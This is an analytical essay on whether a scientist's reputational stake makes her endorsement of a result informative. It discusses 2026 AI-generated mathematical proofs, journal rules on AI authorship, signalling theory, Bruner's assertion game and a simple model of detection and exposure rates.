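# Reputational stake as the epistemic contribution of endorsing a scientific claim

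## What a scientist adds by putting a name to a result

Few readers of a scientific paper can redo the experiment or follow every line of the proof, so their confidence in the result depends partly on who publicly says it is correct. Anyone who says so endorses the result, whether as an author, a guarantor of other people's work, a named reviewer or an outside expert. An endorser who vouches for a mistake loses credibility and some of what depends on it, such as grants, invitations and a hearing for the next claim. That possible loss is the endorser's reputational stake. On a familiar view, this stake is the reason an endorsement is worth anything to a reader.

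In May 2026 OpenAI published a proof, generated by one of its unreleased models, that refuted a conjecture of Paul Erdős about how many pairs among n points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. The technical paper listed only "OpenAI" as its author, as *Authorship in the AI Age* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, noted. Nine mathematicians, including the Fields medallist W. T. Gowers, put their own names to a second text, *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), which gave what they called a "human-verified version" of the proof. Even a reader who could follow neither text would have had some reason to trust the result more after seeing the second.

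But besides adding their names, the nine shortened, simplified and somewhat generalised the proof, and wrote reflections on it. A cleaner comparison would be the same AI-generated file posted twice, once with no name and once with a respected specialist's name and the sentence "I vouch for this". The mathematics is identical, so if the reader is right to trust the second posting more, the extra trust has to rest on something the reader infers about the specialist.

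### What may stand behind a name

A specialist who endorses a result may have done the work, explained it so that others can follow it and look for faults, or checked it. She may also have a reputational stake, meaning that she stands to lose if the result is wrong. She can have this stake without having done any of those things. A laureate who praises a preprint after reading the abstract has a good deal to lose, despite having checked nothing. An anonymous referee who spends a month checking the same preprint thoroughly has almost no public stake in it.

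In the unit-distance case, different parties made these contributions. According to Alon and colleagues, the model generated the mathematics in one go, and people then refined the exposition with Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. OpenAI researchers prompted the model and checked its proof. The nine mathematicians verified the proof again and explained it. If it failed, theirs are the individual names that readers of the second text would remember.

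Ordinary authorship combines contributing to a work with answering for it. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose recommendations set the standard for medical journals, lists four criteria in *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors*, all of which an author must meet: a substantial contribution to the work, a part in drafting or critically reviewing the text, approval of the final version, and agreement to be accountable for all aspects of the work. Accountability here means making sure that someone properly investigates and resolves any question about accuracy or integrity. This duty to respond to problems differs from the reputational stake, which colleagues, rather than a committee, impose by believing the person less afterwards.

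Editors also recognise that readers may draw conclusions from a name in the acknowledgments. ICMJE advises editors to require written permission from everyone thanked in a paper, because an acknowledgment "may imply endorsement" of the paper's data and conclusions.

*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes credit as the currency of the research system, which uses it to allocate jobs, promotion, grants and reputation. An individual who endorses a result holds that credit personally and can lose it, but a company's position is less clear. After the blog Computational Complexity mentioned the OpenAI researchers who prompted and checked the unit-distance proof, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI objected that the achievement belonged to the whole company and that nobody should single out the people at the end of the process. He was talking about credit, but an author line that spreads credit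 across a company also spreads blame. In *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, a later batch of AI-generated proofs, OpenAI declined to claim human authorship because it said this would misrepresent how the results came about, but it wrote that "we take responsibility for their correctness". This is an endorsement, and a public mistake can hurt a company. But a company can also gain commercially from a striking announcement, and a reader cannot tell from its name whose career, if anyone's, would suffer from a mistake.

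### The signal claim and the incentive claim

The argument from reputational stake contains two claims, and they need different evidence.

According to the signal claim, a scientist with credibility to lose would not vouch for a result she doubted. If she vouches for a result, then she believes it, and a competent person's belief is evidence that the result is correct. The risk to her reputation affects which results she endorses without changing the results themselves.

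According to the incentive claim, a scientist has a reason to check a result before endorsing it because a mistake would damage her reputation. She would therefore find errors that would otherwise have survived. If this is true, it does not depend on whether readers think about her motives.

The signal claim and the incentive claim can each hold without the other. A mathematician who has known a proof for twenty years may vouch for it without rechecking it, and her name is still a good signal. A junior researcher may check every line for fear of embarrassment, remain uneasy about one lemma, and sign anyway because he needs the publication. His stake made him check, but his signature doesn't mean he is free of doubt. The signal claim is weakened if people with much to lose often sign results they doubt or haven't thought about, and the incentive claim is weakened if people with a stake check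 no harder than people without one. Scientists also check out of curiosity, habit and conscience, so only the checking beyond that is due to the stake.

Both claims assume that the endorser can tell good work from bad, and a few definitions make this assumption clearer. A reader's prior is the probability she assigns to a result being correct before she learns that anyone has endorsed it, and her posterior is the probability she assigns afterwards. The difference between the two measures how much she has learned from the endorsement. The endorser's detection rate is the probability that she recognizes a wrong result as wrong if she checks it. Someone who would catch nine out of ten wrong proofs of a certain kind has a detection rate of 90 per cent for proofs of that kind.

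Suppose an honest specialist checks 100 results, 60 of them correct, and signs the ones she believes after checking. Suppose also that she never rejects a correct result. With a detection rate of 100 per cent, she signs only the 60 correct results, and a reader who sees her name can be certain that the result is correct. With a detection rate of zero, she signs all 100. A signed result is then 60 per cent likely to be correct, as it was before she checked it, so the posterior equals the prior. She believes everything she signed, as the signal claim predicts, but she would have believed each result whether or not it was correct.

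The incentive claim also fails when an endorser's detection rate is zero. A larger stake may lead her to spend another month checking, but she will still find no errors. If she knows that she cannot judge the work, a large stake can still make her decline to sign. That would be honourable and would spare readers a misleading name, but they would know no more about the result than before. An endorser who does not know how low her detection rate is is a more awkward case, because neither honesty nor fear for her reputation will stop her from signing.

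Real detection rates lie between these extremes and depend on both the person and the kind of work. A specialist may catch nearly every error in a colleague's ten-page proof but very few in a thousand generated pages written in an unfamiliar style. Her reputation comes from the first kind of work, so a reader who relies on it for the second is assuming that her detection rate is the same for both.

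The threat behind the stake also depends on the exposure rate, which is the probability that other people later find an error the scientist endorsed and trace it back to her. If that probability is tiny, she is under little threat even if her reputation is great. An error that is hard for the endorser to find is likely to be hard for other readers too, which lowers the exposure rate. But exposure can still come fast, because there are many other readers, with years to look and tools of their own. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 AI-generated mathematical preprints. The next day it withdrew three of them over a sign error that invalidated an argument in one and affected the other two, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*, which cites Retraction Watch. Exposure also requires someone to have endorsed the error.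 OpenAI had consulted an outside advisory group of mathematicians about the release, but the group had not endorsed the findings, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, so its members had not staked their credibility on the three papers.

### Why a human name has to supply the accountability

Under publishing rules, an AI system cannot vouch for its own results. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE, 2023), which advises journal editors and publishers, holds that AI tools do not qualify as authors because they "cannot take responsibility for the submitted work". It adds that they are not legal entities, and so cannot declare conflicts of interest or manage copyright. COPE holds human authors "fully responsible for the content of their manuscript", including whatever an AI tool produced.

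ICMJE gives much the same reason. Its authorship criteria exclude chatbots because they "cannot be responsible for the accuracy, integrity, and originality of the work". In January 2026 the committee added a separate section on AI (ICMJE, 2026). ICMJE's *Use of AI by Authors* now extends the exclusion to "other AI-assisted tools" and holds humans responsible for any submitted material that involved AI. The introduction to the new section, ICMJE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing*, explains that someone has to be responsible because AI can produce "authoritative-sounding output that can be incorrect, incomplete, or biased". Individual journals have followed. In *AI policies for authors, reviewers, and editors at the JCI*, Jackson, Williams and colleagues (2026) promise that the *Journal of Clinical Investigation* will not penalize authors for using AI, and hold them responsible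 for verifying what it produces.

These rules settle who answers for an error, but they don't give that person the ability to find it. An editor can require authors to review AI output carefully, but care helps only as far as they can detect errors. Chesterman and Loy (2026) write in *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that unreliable and opaque AI systems undermine researchers' ability to reproduce or audit claims for which they remain, "in theory at least", responsible. *When disclosure rules are not enough* (2026) holds that a contributor's responsibility for a claim is more than nominal only if she has sufficient access to the reasons on which the claim depends. She must be able to evaluate the result in a way that suits its role in the work, but she need not be able to produce it from scratch.

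One objection is that human science often fails this test already. *When disclosure rules are not enough* reports an argument by Levy (2025) that in very large collaborations there is often nobody who can answer for the whole paper, so inability to answer is a poor reason to exclude AI in particular. The Higgs boson paper that Computational Complexity uses as a comparison has nearly three thousand authors, and probably none of them could check all of it. The objection is right about whole papers but weaker about their parts. ICMJE expects each author to be able to say which co-authors are responsible for which parts, and to have confidence in the integrity of those co-authors' contributions. Each part of a large collaboration's paper can therefore be traced to a person who understood it and would suffer if it were wrong. A proof that a model generated in one go may be traceable only to a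 system that has no career to damage.

In *Project Rachel*, Monperrus, Baudry and Vidal (2025) created an academic identity, "Rachel So", and published more than ten AI-generated papers under that name on their own web server between March and October 2025. Each paper disclosed that its author was an "AI scientist". A bachelor's thesis cited one, and a computer science journal invited Rachel So to review a manuscript, apparently unaware that she was an AI. This was a single small case, but it shows that a name can attract some scholarly recognition when there is nobody of that name to hold to account. Vidal and Monperrus (2026), in *AICID*, propose that every AI author carry an identifier tied to an accountable human. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) proposes recording the machine's contribution in detail while keeping "human guarantors" for the paper's integrity. Under both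 proposals, a machine could do the work, but a person would still have something to lose by it.

*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* argues instead that readers should judge a result by whether it is correct, new and useful, and by how it has been checked, regardless of who or what produced it. This is sound advice for readers who can assess correctness. Most cannot, and they must also take someone's word for what checking was done. A detailed public record of the checks would serve them better than a name alone, but a name is often all they get.

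### What Lean checks, and what it leaves to people

In mathematics, a computer can now do part of the checking. A person or a model writes a proof as code in the programming language Lean, which checks that every step follows logically from the ones before it. Code that passes is a Lean formalisation of the proof. Lean cannot determine whether the theorem proved in the code is the one claimed in words. People have to judge that match, called statement fidelity, by reading the definitions and the final statement. A mistake there can leave the claim unproved even though the code passes. For example, if the assumptions in the code contradict one another, any conclusion follows from them.

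Code and prose can also differ in the argument itself. In September 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, together with a Lean formalisation. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reported that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge then showed that the code does not correspond to the paper. Hansen thinks the code does reflect a solution, so the theorem is probably true. But a mathematician who had vouched for the written proof because the code passed Lean's check would have been vouching for an argument that Lean had never checked.

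Formalisation thus changes which skills an endorser needs, because she can leave the logic to the program and concentrate on the statement, where she may be far more likely to catch an error than in the proof. In November 2026, five physicists declared themselves satisfied with part of a solution to the Yang–Mills problem after checking that the Lean code matched the problem. They were among the Shepherds, the outside experts whom OpenAI had asked to examine and explain its models' results. They said they "do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page proof in ordinary mathematical language, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*.

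## Theory: is a risk to reputation a costly signal?

### Peirce's affidavit

In the early 1900s the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce explained assertion by comparing it to an affidavit. A man who writes out a false sentence to practise his handwriting faces no penalty. If he then swears before a notary that the sentence is true, he can be punished for swearing falsely, so a judge and jury treat his oath as some evidence that it is true. Peirce thought an ordinary assertion differs from an oath only in that its penalties are lighter and less certain.

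*Peirce on Assertion, Speech Acts, and Taking Responsibility* collects Peirce's scattered remarks on assertion. In one of them he wrote that if lying didn't endanger the speaker's esteem or have any other consequence the speaker wanted to avoid, the listener would have "no reason to believe the assertion". Nobody puts much trust in "I am perfectly delighted to see you", because nobody suffers for saying it falsely. Peirce's argument is an early form of the claim that a risk to reputation is a costly signal. The acceptance of social responsibility is one of three accounts of assertion that *Peirce's Theories of Assertion* finds in his later work.

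Peirce was inconsistent about what triggers the penalty. In one definition, the speaker is penalized if others become convinced both that his claim was false and that he believed it false when he made it. In another, he is liable "in case it should not be true", unless he has a good excuse. The incentive claim depends on the second kind of penalty, because a penalty for being wrong gives a scientist a reason to check a claim before endorsing it. If only lying were penalized, she would be free to endorse anything she believed, however carelessly she came to believe it.

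He also saw that penalties cannot be the only reason for believing people. People penalize false assertions because they mislead those who believe them, so people must have been inclined to believe one another before there were any penalties. The penalties then strengthen that inclination. Similarly, a scientist has a reputational stake only because readers already trust her to some degree.

A person can also accept liability for a claim without believing it. The philosopher John MacFarlane gives the example of a lawyer who signs a contract to defend her client's innocence against all challenges. She can tell her family that he is guilty without contradicting herself. She took on the liability for a fee, and a scientist might likewise back a result she doubts if the reward were large enough. A penalty makes an endorsement informative only if it deters people who doubt the result more than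 it deters people who believe it. Legal penalties may sometimes do this. *Free Speech and Cheap Talk* (Hemel and Porat, 2019) argues that liability for defamation can have a "warming effect", making statements more credible because the speaker could have to pay for false ones.

### Handicaps and deterrents

Biologists face a similar puzzle about animals. A peacock benefits from seeming healthy whether or not he is, so it is not obvious why peahens should trust any display of health. Amotz Zahavi proposed in 1975 that some displays are reliable because they burden the animal. A large tail takes energy to grow and makes escape harder, and a sickly bird can't sustain one. Such a display is a handicap, meaning a signal that stays honest because it is costly to send, and more costly for dishonest senders.

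Mitchell Green applied this idea to speech in 2009. According to Bruner's *Assertions* (2024), Green held that a speaker who asserts something makes herself liable to lose credibility if she flouts the norms of assertion, for example by asserting something without believing it on very good evidence. This risk is supposed to make her assertion strong evidence of her belief. *Self-Expression in Speech* (2021) describes the wider theory behind this, in which assertions, promises and apologies all exist partly to give listeners evidence of what the speaker thinks or feels.

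In a later chapter, *Assertion and Convention*, Green says more cautiously that assertion is "analogous" to a handicap. He also divides the speaker's commitment into parts. Someone who asserts a claim is right or wrong depending on whether it is true, is sincere only if she believes it, and owes strong reasons if challenged. Someone who offers the claim as a conjecture is equally right or wrong, but owes much weaker reasons. If a proof failed, a speaker who had said "I vouch for this proof" and one who had said "this proof looks right to me" would both be mistaken, but colleagues could fairly expect the first to have done more before speaking.

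Peter Graham objected in 2020 that assertions are not handicaps. Even a healthy peacock is burdened by his tail, but making an honest assertion is no burden to an honest speaker. Graham added that a handicap signals the quality that it wastes. Bruner illustrates this with a suburbanite who shows that he has money by wasting it on an 80,000-dollar pickup truck to fetch groceries. Credibility doesn't fit this pattern, because people don't show that they have it by wasting it.

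Graham concluded that the norms of assertion are deterrents. A deterrent is a penalty that falls on a sender only if somebody catches her signalling falsely. For it to work, somebody must be able to verify whether the signal was honest, the receiver must be able to punish the sender, and the penalty must exceed what the sender gains by deceit. Elsewhere, in *The Function of Assertion and Social Norms*, Graham (2019) argues that people keep making assertions because hearers gain true information and speakers gain influence over what hearers believe. If hearers stopped benefiting, they would stop believing, and speakers would lose their influence.

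Graham's description fits reputational stake better than Green's does, because a mathematician who endorses a correct proof ordinarily loses nothing by it. But Graham's first condition is harder to meet than it sounds. A critic who finds a mistake in an endorsed proof can seldom show that the endorser knew about it. Colleagues therefore have to punish error as a proxy for dishonesty or leave most dishonesty unpunished.

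### A game of assertion and inspection

Bruner accepts that reputational penalties are deterrents and asks how much a listener can learn from an assertion backed only by a deterrent. In his game, Alf wants to open a bakery and Betty has inherited enough money to pay for it. With probability *q* the market is favourable and Alf believes that it is. Otherwise it is unfavourable and he knows it, but he still wants the money. In an unfavourable market, he can follow the norms and say nothing, or break them and assert that the market is favourable. Betty can take him at his word or investigate.

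In a favourable market, the bakery succeeds and both players receive 1. In an unfavourable market, if Alf stays silent, he receives 0 and Betty receives 1. If he lies and she believes him, he receives 1 and she receives 0. Investigating costs Betty *m*. If she catches a lie, she refuses to invest and pays a further *c* to punish Alf, who loses credibility worth *s*.

No pair of fixed strategies is stable. If Alf is always honest, Betty wastes her money by investigating, so she stops. Once she stops, Alf does better by lying. If he lies often, she has a reason to investigate again. The stable outcome is a mixed equilibrium, in which each player randomises at a rate that leaves the other with nothing to gain by changing strategy.

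Let *f* be the probability that Alf lies when the market is unfavourable. If Betty trusts him, she expects 1 − (1 − *q*)*f*, since she loses only when the market is unfavourable and he lies. If she investigates, she never makes a bad investment but expects 1 − *m* − (1 − *q*)*fc* after costs. These amounts are equal when *f* = *m* / [(1 − *q*)(1 − *c*)], so Alf lies at this rate. Alf is indifferent between lying and silence when Betty investigates with probability 1 / (1 + *s*).

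Before Alf speaks, Betty's probability that he believes the market is favourable is *q*. By Bayes' rule, her probability after his assertion is *q* / [*q* + *m*/(1 − *c*)]. In Bruner's main example, *q* = 0.66, *m* = 0.2 and *c* = 0.4. The assertion raises her probability only from 0.66 to 0.6644, because Alf lies in 98 per cent of unfavourable markets.

The table gives results for several values, with *c* = 0.4 throughout. Bruner reports the posteriors in the first three rows; the rates of lying and the last row follow from his formulas.

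| Prior (*q*) | Cost of investigating (*m*) | Share of bad markets in which Alf lies | Posterior after the assertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.2 | 34% | 0.029 |
| 0.50 | 0.2 | 67% | 0.60 |
| 0.66 | 0.2 | 98% | 0.6644 |
| 0.66 | 0.02 | 10% | 0.95 |

Bruner admits that his main example is somewhat extreme. With *m* = 0.2 and *c* = 0.4, the mixed equilibrium exists only while *q* is below two thirds, and 0.66 is just under that limit. Above it, a bad market is so unlikely that investigating is never worthwhile, even if Alf always lies. Alf therefore always says that the market is favourable, and Betty learns nothing from it. When only a deterrent keeps a speaker honest, the listener learns little from an assertion if she already thought it likely and checking it is expensive.

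For comparison, Bruner considers a handicap that works perfectly, so that Alf asserts only what he believes and the posterior is 1. He measures evidential support by the logarithm of the posterior divided by the prior. With a prior of 0.66, the handicap gives 0.4155. He prints 0.0291 for the deterrent, but this appears to be a slip, since the logarithm of 0.6644/0.66 is about 0.0067. With the corrected figure, the contrast is larger, and the handicap gives roughly sixty times as much support as the deterrent.

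### Why a larger stake need not help

The penalty *s* does not appear in the formula for the posterior. If Alf's penalty for losing credibility is 1, Betty investigates half the time. If it is 9, she investigates one time in ten. Because she investigates less when the penalty is harsher, lying stays exactly as tempting as before. How often Alf lies depends on Betty's payoffs, which *s* does not affect.

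This result counts against the view that an eminent scientist's endorsement is worth more because the scientist has more reputation to lose. If the game described science accurately, a reader would be wrong to trust a Fields medallist over a junior researcher for that reason alone. She might still have other reasons, such as the medallist's competence.

Whether it describes science depends on who investigates. In the game, the investigator is the person deciding whether to believe the claim, and inspecting it lowers that person's payoff. But mathematicians often check a proof because they want to use it, learn its method or get credit for finding a gap. Suppose such people expose one false endorsement in ten, whatever the endorser's reputation. If a false endorsement brings a gain of 1, a penalty of 5 creates an expected loss of 0.5, so the endorser still gains by lying. A penalty of 20 raises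 the expected loss to 2, which is more than the gain. The size of the stake matters again because the exposure rate no longer falls as the stake rises.

Bruner considers a version of this reply. If an all-knowing third party cared only about stopping violations, speakers would never lie, but he thinks real communities can rarely, if ever, rely on anyone so selfless. Anyone who enforces a norm has limited time and will check less when violations seem rare. Treating the rate of violation as fixed commits what the political scientist George Tsebelis called the Robinson Crusoe fallacy, which mistakes a game against other people for a decision made alone. This applies to science too, because a famous endorser may persuade would-be critics that there is nothing to find. But critics can be useful without being selfless, as long as they still have reasons to look when the author seems trustworthy,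 and in an active field some of them do.

The game is limited as a guide to science in a more basic way, because Bruner assumes that Alf never errs in assessing the market. Alf believes the market is favourable if and only if it is, so in the terms of the argument from reputational stake, his detection rate is 100 per cent. The only question left is whether he is sincere, and evidence that he believes the claim is equally strong evidence that it is true. Bruner also assumes that Betty's investigations are infallible, to give deterrence its best chance. Insincerity alone therefore makes the evidence in Bruner's example weak, before any allowance for endorsers who honestly miss errors.

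Bruner suspects that the same analysis covers people who believe what they assert but lack good evidence for it. They also gain by speaking and would rather not be found out. That would extend the argument from lying to careless endorsement, though he does not work out that case.

### Guilt as a penalty without a policeman

Deterrents do badly in Bruner's game because whoever enforces them bears a loss. Bruner therefore considers a penalty that the speaker imposes on himself. If Alf feels guilty whenever he lies, and the guilt outweighs the gain, he will not lie even when he is certain that Betty will never investigate. If Betty knows this about him, she can take his assertion as conclusive evidence that he believes it. Neither bears a loss, because Alf does not lie and so feels no guilt, and Betty does not need to investigate.

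Bruner calls guilt "handicap-like". A dishonest sender suffers it whatever the receiver does, as with a handicap and unlike a deterrent. He concedes that Graham would probably refuse to call it a handicap, because a handicap wastes the thing the sender is trying to show. Alf is trying to show a belief, which guilt does not use up.

Guilt makes assertions more credible even if some people lack it. Suppose that nine speakers in ten would feel too guilty to lie and the tenth always lies when it suits him. With Bruner's other numbers, an assertion from a randomly chosen speaker raises the probability that he believes the claim from 0.66 to 0.95. Betty still has no reason to investigate, because lies are rare and the cost of investigating is high. Without any guilt, she would reach the same posterior if investigating cost a tenth as much.

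Readers cannot see whether an endorser is prone to guilt, however, and someone who isn't has good reason to pretend to be. Readers have to judge from the endorser's record or from what colleagues say about her. Neither guilt nor fear for one's reputation helps with an error that the endorser has sincerely missed.

### Whether punishment makes a signal costly

It may seem odd to call a signal costly because a deterrent backs it, since the deterrent imposes no cost on honest people. John Maynard Smith and David Harper don't call such signals costly in their standard survey of animal signalling, and neither do William Searcy and Stephen Nowicki in theirs. They point out that honest signals can have no cost under deterrence. They also think that punishment needs its own explanation, since the punisher spends time and effort and may get hurt.

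Fraser (2011), in *Costly signalling theories*, thinks both pairs define the category too narrowly. He argues that a signal is reliable because it costs a dishonest sender more than an honest one, so the honest sender's cost can be zero. He cites a model by Michael Lachmann and colleagues in which an animal can advertise its true quality at no cost but dies if it exaggerates, so receivers can trust the signal completely. Bruner uses the same model against Graham's claim that honest senders of a handicap must bear a cost. The model does not affect Graham's other objection, that speakers do not show credibility by wasting it.

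Fraser replies to the objection that punishing is costly by pointing out that predators also spend energy on attacks, yet biologists count the risk of predation as a signalling cost. Punishers may gain enough to make up for their effort. He also reports a suggestion from the philosopher Kim Sterelny that punishment can be a by-product of choosing partners. If everyone is already deciding whom to work with, avoiding a known liar takes no extra effort.

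Scientific credibility works much like this, since a colleague loses nothing by ceasing to believe a careless endorser. In Bruner's game, punishment is free when *c* is zero. With *q* = 0.66 and *m* = 0.2, setting *c* to zero raises the posterior from 0.6644 to 0.77. Betty now learns something from the assertion, but finding out whether Alf lied still reduces her payoff.

An endorsement backed by a reputational stake is a costly signal by Fraser's definition, but not a handicap in Zahavi's original sense. Calling it a costly signal does not make it more informative than Bruner's game allows. Fraser and Bruner disagree less than their different terms make it seem, because Fraser asks what kind of mechanism could make a signal reliable, while Bruner asks how reliable this one will be when people behave strategically.

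Fraser sorts signalling costs into intrinsic costs, such as the energy needed to grow a tail, and costs imposed by other animals. Lachmann and colleagues predict that imposed costs will keep signals honest where receivers can easily verify them, and that intrinsic costs will do so elsewhere. If they are right, a reputational penalty is poorly suited to claims that are hard to check, such as a very long proof. Fraser offers some possible counterexamples, while warning that biologists still dispute the details. For instance, parents cannot easily tell how hungry a chick is, but the danger of attracting a predator, a third party for whom the signal is not meant, may discourage a well-fed chick from begging loudly.

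Hostile experts could do something similar for a reader who cannot check a proof herself. But a hawk can catch a noisy chick without knowing whether it is hungry, whereas critics have to find the mistake in a proof before they can damage an endorser's reputation over it. The critics therefore need to be able to check the proof themselves.

### Sanctions and character in science

Philosophers of science have had a similar dispute about whether scientists are right to trust one another because cheating is not in their colleagues' interest or because their colleagues are decent people.

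Michel Blais defended the first view in *Epistemic Tit for Tat* (1987). He modelled scientific trust on the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In any single round of this game, each player does better by cheating, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both cheat. When the same players meet repeatedly, each can reward cooperation with cooperation and answer cheating with cheating. Scientists depend on one another's results over long careers, so a cheat risks losing far more than he gains. The view is attractive because it explains how rivals and strangers can reasonably trust each other without knowing each other's morals.

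In a standard set of payoffs, each player receives 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both cheat, while a lone cheat receives 5. Cheating once therefore gains 2. If colleagues find out and never cooperate with the cheat again, he loses 2 in every later round. If discovery is certain, the loss cancels the gain if he expects one more round. If colleagues discover one cheat in ten, he must expect ten more rounds. Blais's mechanism is therefore strongest for someone in mid-career in a field where errors are discovered. It is weaker for an eminent scientist close to retirement, who may have few rounds left, unless she cares how people will remember her.

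Sperber (2001), in *An Evolutionary Perspective on Testimony and Argumentation*, doubts that repeated interaction makes people truthful, though he is writing about communication in general. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, it makes sense to answer any cheating by refusing to cooperate for a while, but it often makes no sense to stop listening to someone because she lied once. She may have reason to be honest on most other topics, and she may know things the listener can't learn from anyone else. People therefore adjust their trust to the speaker, the situation and the subject, and a speaker seldom loses all her credibility over an occasional lie, even if it is discovered. Some lies are also more believable than the truth, and powerful people may value a flatterer's loyalty above her accuracy.

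These objections apply only partly to published science. Anyone able to read a proof can judge it without trusting the person who presents it, and Sperber notes that even a known liar can convince an audience of a mathematical truth by giving a clear proof. But how carefully an endorser checked the proof is private information of the kind he describes. Other experts can discover that the proof is wrong without learning whether she spent a month or an afternoon checking it.

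John Hardwig defended the second view in *The Role of Trust in Knowledge* (1991). On his account, a reader who relies on a scientist's word needs her to be truthful, competent and conscientious, and to judge correctly how far her competence extends. His strongest argument against Blais is that prudence alone will not always keep a scientist honest, because some cheating is unlikely to be discovered. Referees do not usually see the raw data, and few scientists repeat other people's experiments. Better policing would help, but readers would then have to trust those who do it. But most readers have never met the scientist and cannot judge her character, which is a problem for Hardwig's view. Blais can answer that sanctions let them trust her anyway.

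Karen Frost-Arnold took up this dispute in *Moral Trust and Scientific Collaboration* (2013). She accepts that sanctions influence people but argues that self-interest cannot account for all the trust that scientists reasonably place in one another. Her strongest case is a junior researcher who shares unpublished ideas with a powerful senior colleague. If he steals them, the junior researcher may be unable to punish him, and complaining could harm her more than him. She would be foolish to collaborate if only fear of sanctions restrained him, but collaborating can be rational when she has good reason to think he cares about treating her fairly. Frost-Arnold adds that relying on self-interest can be self-defeating, drawing on the history of mid-twentieth-century industrial laboratories.

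Someone outside the field who reads an endorsed proof is in an even weaker position than the junior researcher. Unlike Bruner's Betty, who could have paid to investigate, she cannot find the error, and the endorser would not notice if she never believed them again. Only other specialists can penalize the endorser, and most of what she can learn about the endorser's character also comes from them.

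## Theory: what a name tells the reader when its owner can miss the error

Bruner's game leaves out endorsers who honestly check a result but miss the error. The small model below includes them. It was developed for this report from components that are standard in economics.

### Sign, check or decline

A scientist receives a result produced by another person or an AI system. The result is correct with probability *p*, which is also the readers' prior. She can decline to endorse it, which gives her zero utility. She can also endorse it unchecked, or check it and endorse it if she finds no error. Checking takes time and effort, which lowers her utility by *k*. A correct result always passes her check, and a wrong one fails with probability *d*, her detection rate.

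An endorser gains a benefit *B*, such as a publication or attention, whether or not the result is correct. If it is wrong, other people expose the error with probability *x*, the exposure rate, and she then loses *L*, her reputational stake. She therefore loses *xL* on average when she endorses a wrong result.

If she endorses a result without checking it, she expects *B* − (1 − *p*)*xL*. If she checks first, she expects *pB* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)(*B* − *xL*) − *k*. In the second formula, the first term is the benefit from correct results. The middle term covers wrong results that she misses, which bring the same benefit but also the risk of exposure. When she catches an error, she declines to endorse the result and loses only *k*.

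Suppose readers know that she checked. She signs every correct result and a fraction 1 − *d* of the wrong ones, so the posterior probability that a signed result is correct is *p* / [*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)]. If *d* is zero, this equals *p*. The stake *L* does not appear in the formula. It may affect whether she checks, but once readers know that she has, it does not change how informative her signature is.

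Checking changes what she does only when the result is wrong and she notices, which happens with probability (1 − *p*)*d*. She then avoids an expected loss of *xL* and gives up *B*. Checking therefore beats endorsing unchecked only if (1 − *p*)*d*(*xL* − *B*) is at least *k*, which is the incentive claim in algebra. The condition includes the stake, but multiplied by the detection rate, so a scientist who finds few errors needs a very large stake before checking is worth her time, and with a stake that large she may prefer not to sign at all.

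A check is worth most to her when she is undecided between signing unchecked and declining, which is when *B* = (1 − *p*)*xL*. Substituting this into the left-hand side of the condition gives *pdB*, the most a check can ever be worth to her. A smaller stake gives her less to fear from signing unchecked, while a larger one makes signing less attractive even after a check, because she could still have missed an error. If *pdB* is below *k*, no stake will induce her to check, and raising *L* moves her straight from signing unchecked to declining.

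For example, let *p* = 0.8, *B* = 1, *x* = 0.5, *L* = 8 and *k* = 0.2. A scientist with a detection rate of 60 per cent expects 0.36 from checking and 0.20 from signing unchecked, so she checks, and her signature raises the reader's probability from 0.80 to 0.91. A scientist with a detection rate of 10 per cent expects 0.06 from checking, so she signs unchecked and the reader's probability stays at 0.80. Because her *pdB* is 0.08, which is below *k*, a larger *L* would never make her check, and above *L* = 10 she declines to sign.

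| Loss if exposed (*L*) | Detection rate of 60% | Detection rate of 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Signs unchecked; posterior 0.80 | Signs unchecked; posterior 0.80 |
| 8 | Checks; posterior 0.91 | Signs unchecked; posterior 0.80 |
| 12 | Checks; posterior 0.91 | Declines |
| 20 | Declines | Declines |

At the higher detection rate, she checks if her stake is between about 5.3 and 17. If the detection rate is below 25 per cent, she doesn't check, whatever her stake.

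Readers usually cannot see whether an endorser checked. If half of the endorsers check and catch an error 60 per cent of the time, while the other half sign without checking, a signature raises the probability that the claim is correct only to 0.85. Marks of quality can likewise stop indicating that work was checked. Lovén (2026), in *AI-augmented science and the new institutional scarcities*, cites a test of articles with an open-data badge in one journal issue, where only one in fourteen fully reproduced.

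### Knowing the source without knowing the result

An endorser with a detection rate of zero gains nothing by checking, but she may have used an AI system for a year and seen how often its results failed. Signing unchecked benefits her only if she thinks the system's error rate is at most *B*/(*xL*), which is 25 per cent in the example. A reader who knows roughly what she stands to gain and lose can infer from her signature that she thinks the error rate is no higher than that.

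Suppose the reader thinks the system that produced a proof is equally likely to be a good one, which errs in 10 per cent of cases, or a poor one, which errs in 50 per cent. The reader's prior probability that the proof is correct is then 0.7. The endorser cannot detect mistakes in the proof, but she knows whether the system is good or poor. She signs only if it is good, so her signature raises the reader's probability to 0.9.

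The size of the stake matters here, unlike in Bruner's game. With *L* = 2 the limit is 100 per cent and she would sign for either system, but with *L* = 50 it is 4 per cent and she would sign for neither. A reader can thus infer a lower maximum error rate from an eminent scientist's name than from a junior researcher's, provided the eminent scientist has more to lose.

But she would give the same endorsement to every result from the good system. If she signed 100 of them, about ten would be wrong, and her signatures would not help anyone find out which. A reader who had a public record of the system's past errors would learn nothing more from her name. The three preprints that OpenAI withdrew are a start on such a record, but nobody can have examined the rest of that release properly in a day. A past error rate may also be a poor guide to a problem harder than any the system has tried.

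Many experts fall between these cases. A mathematician who cannot follow a proof can still check whether its conclusion contradicts something she knows or fails in a few simple examples. These checks can expose some false theorems, but not a faulty proof of a true one. Her endorsement would then be evidence about the theorem but not about the proof.

### False alarms, effort and errors that nobody finds

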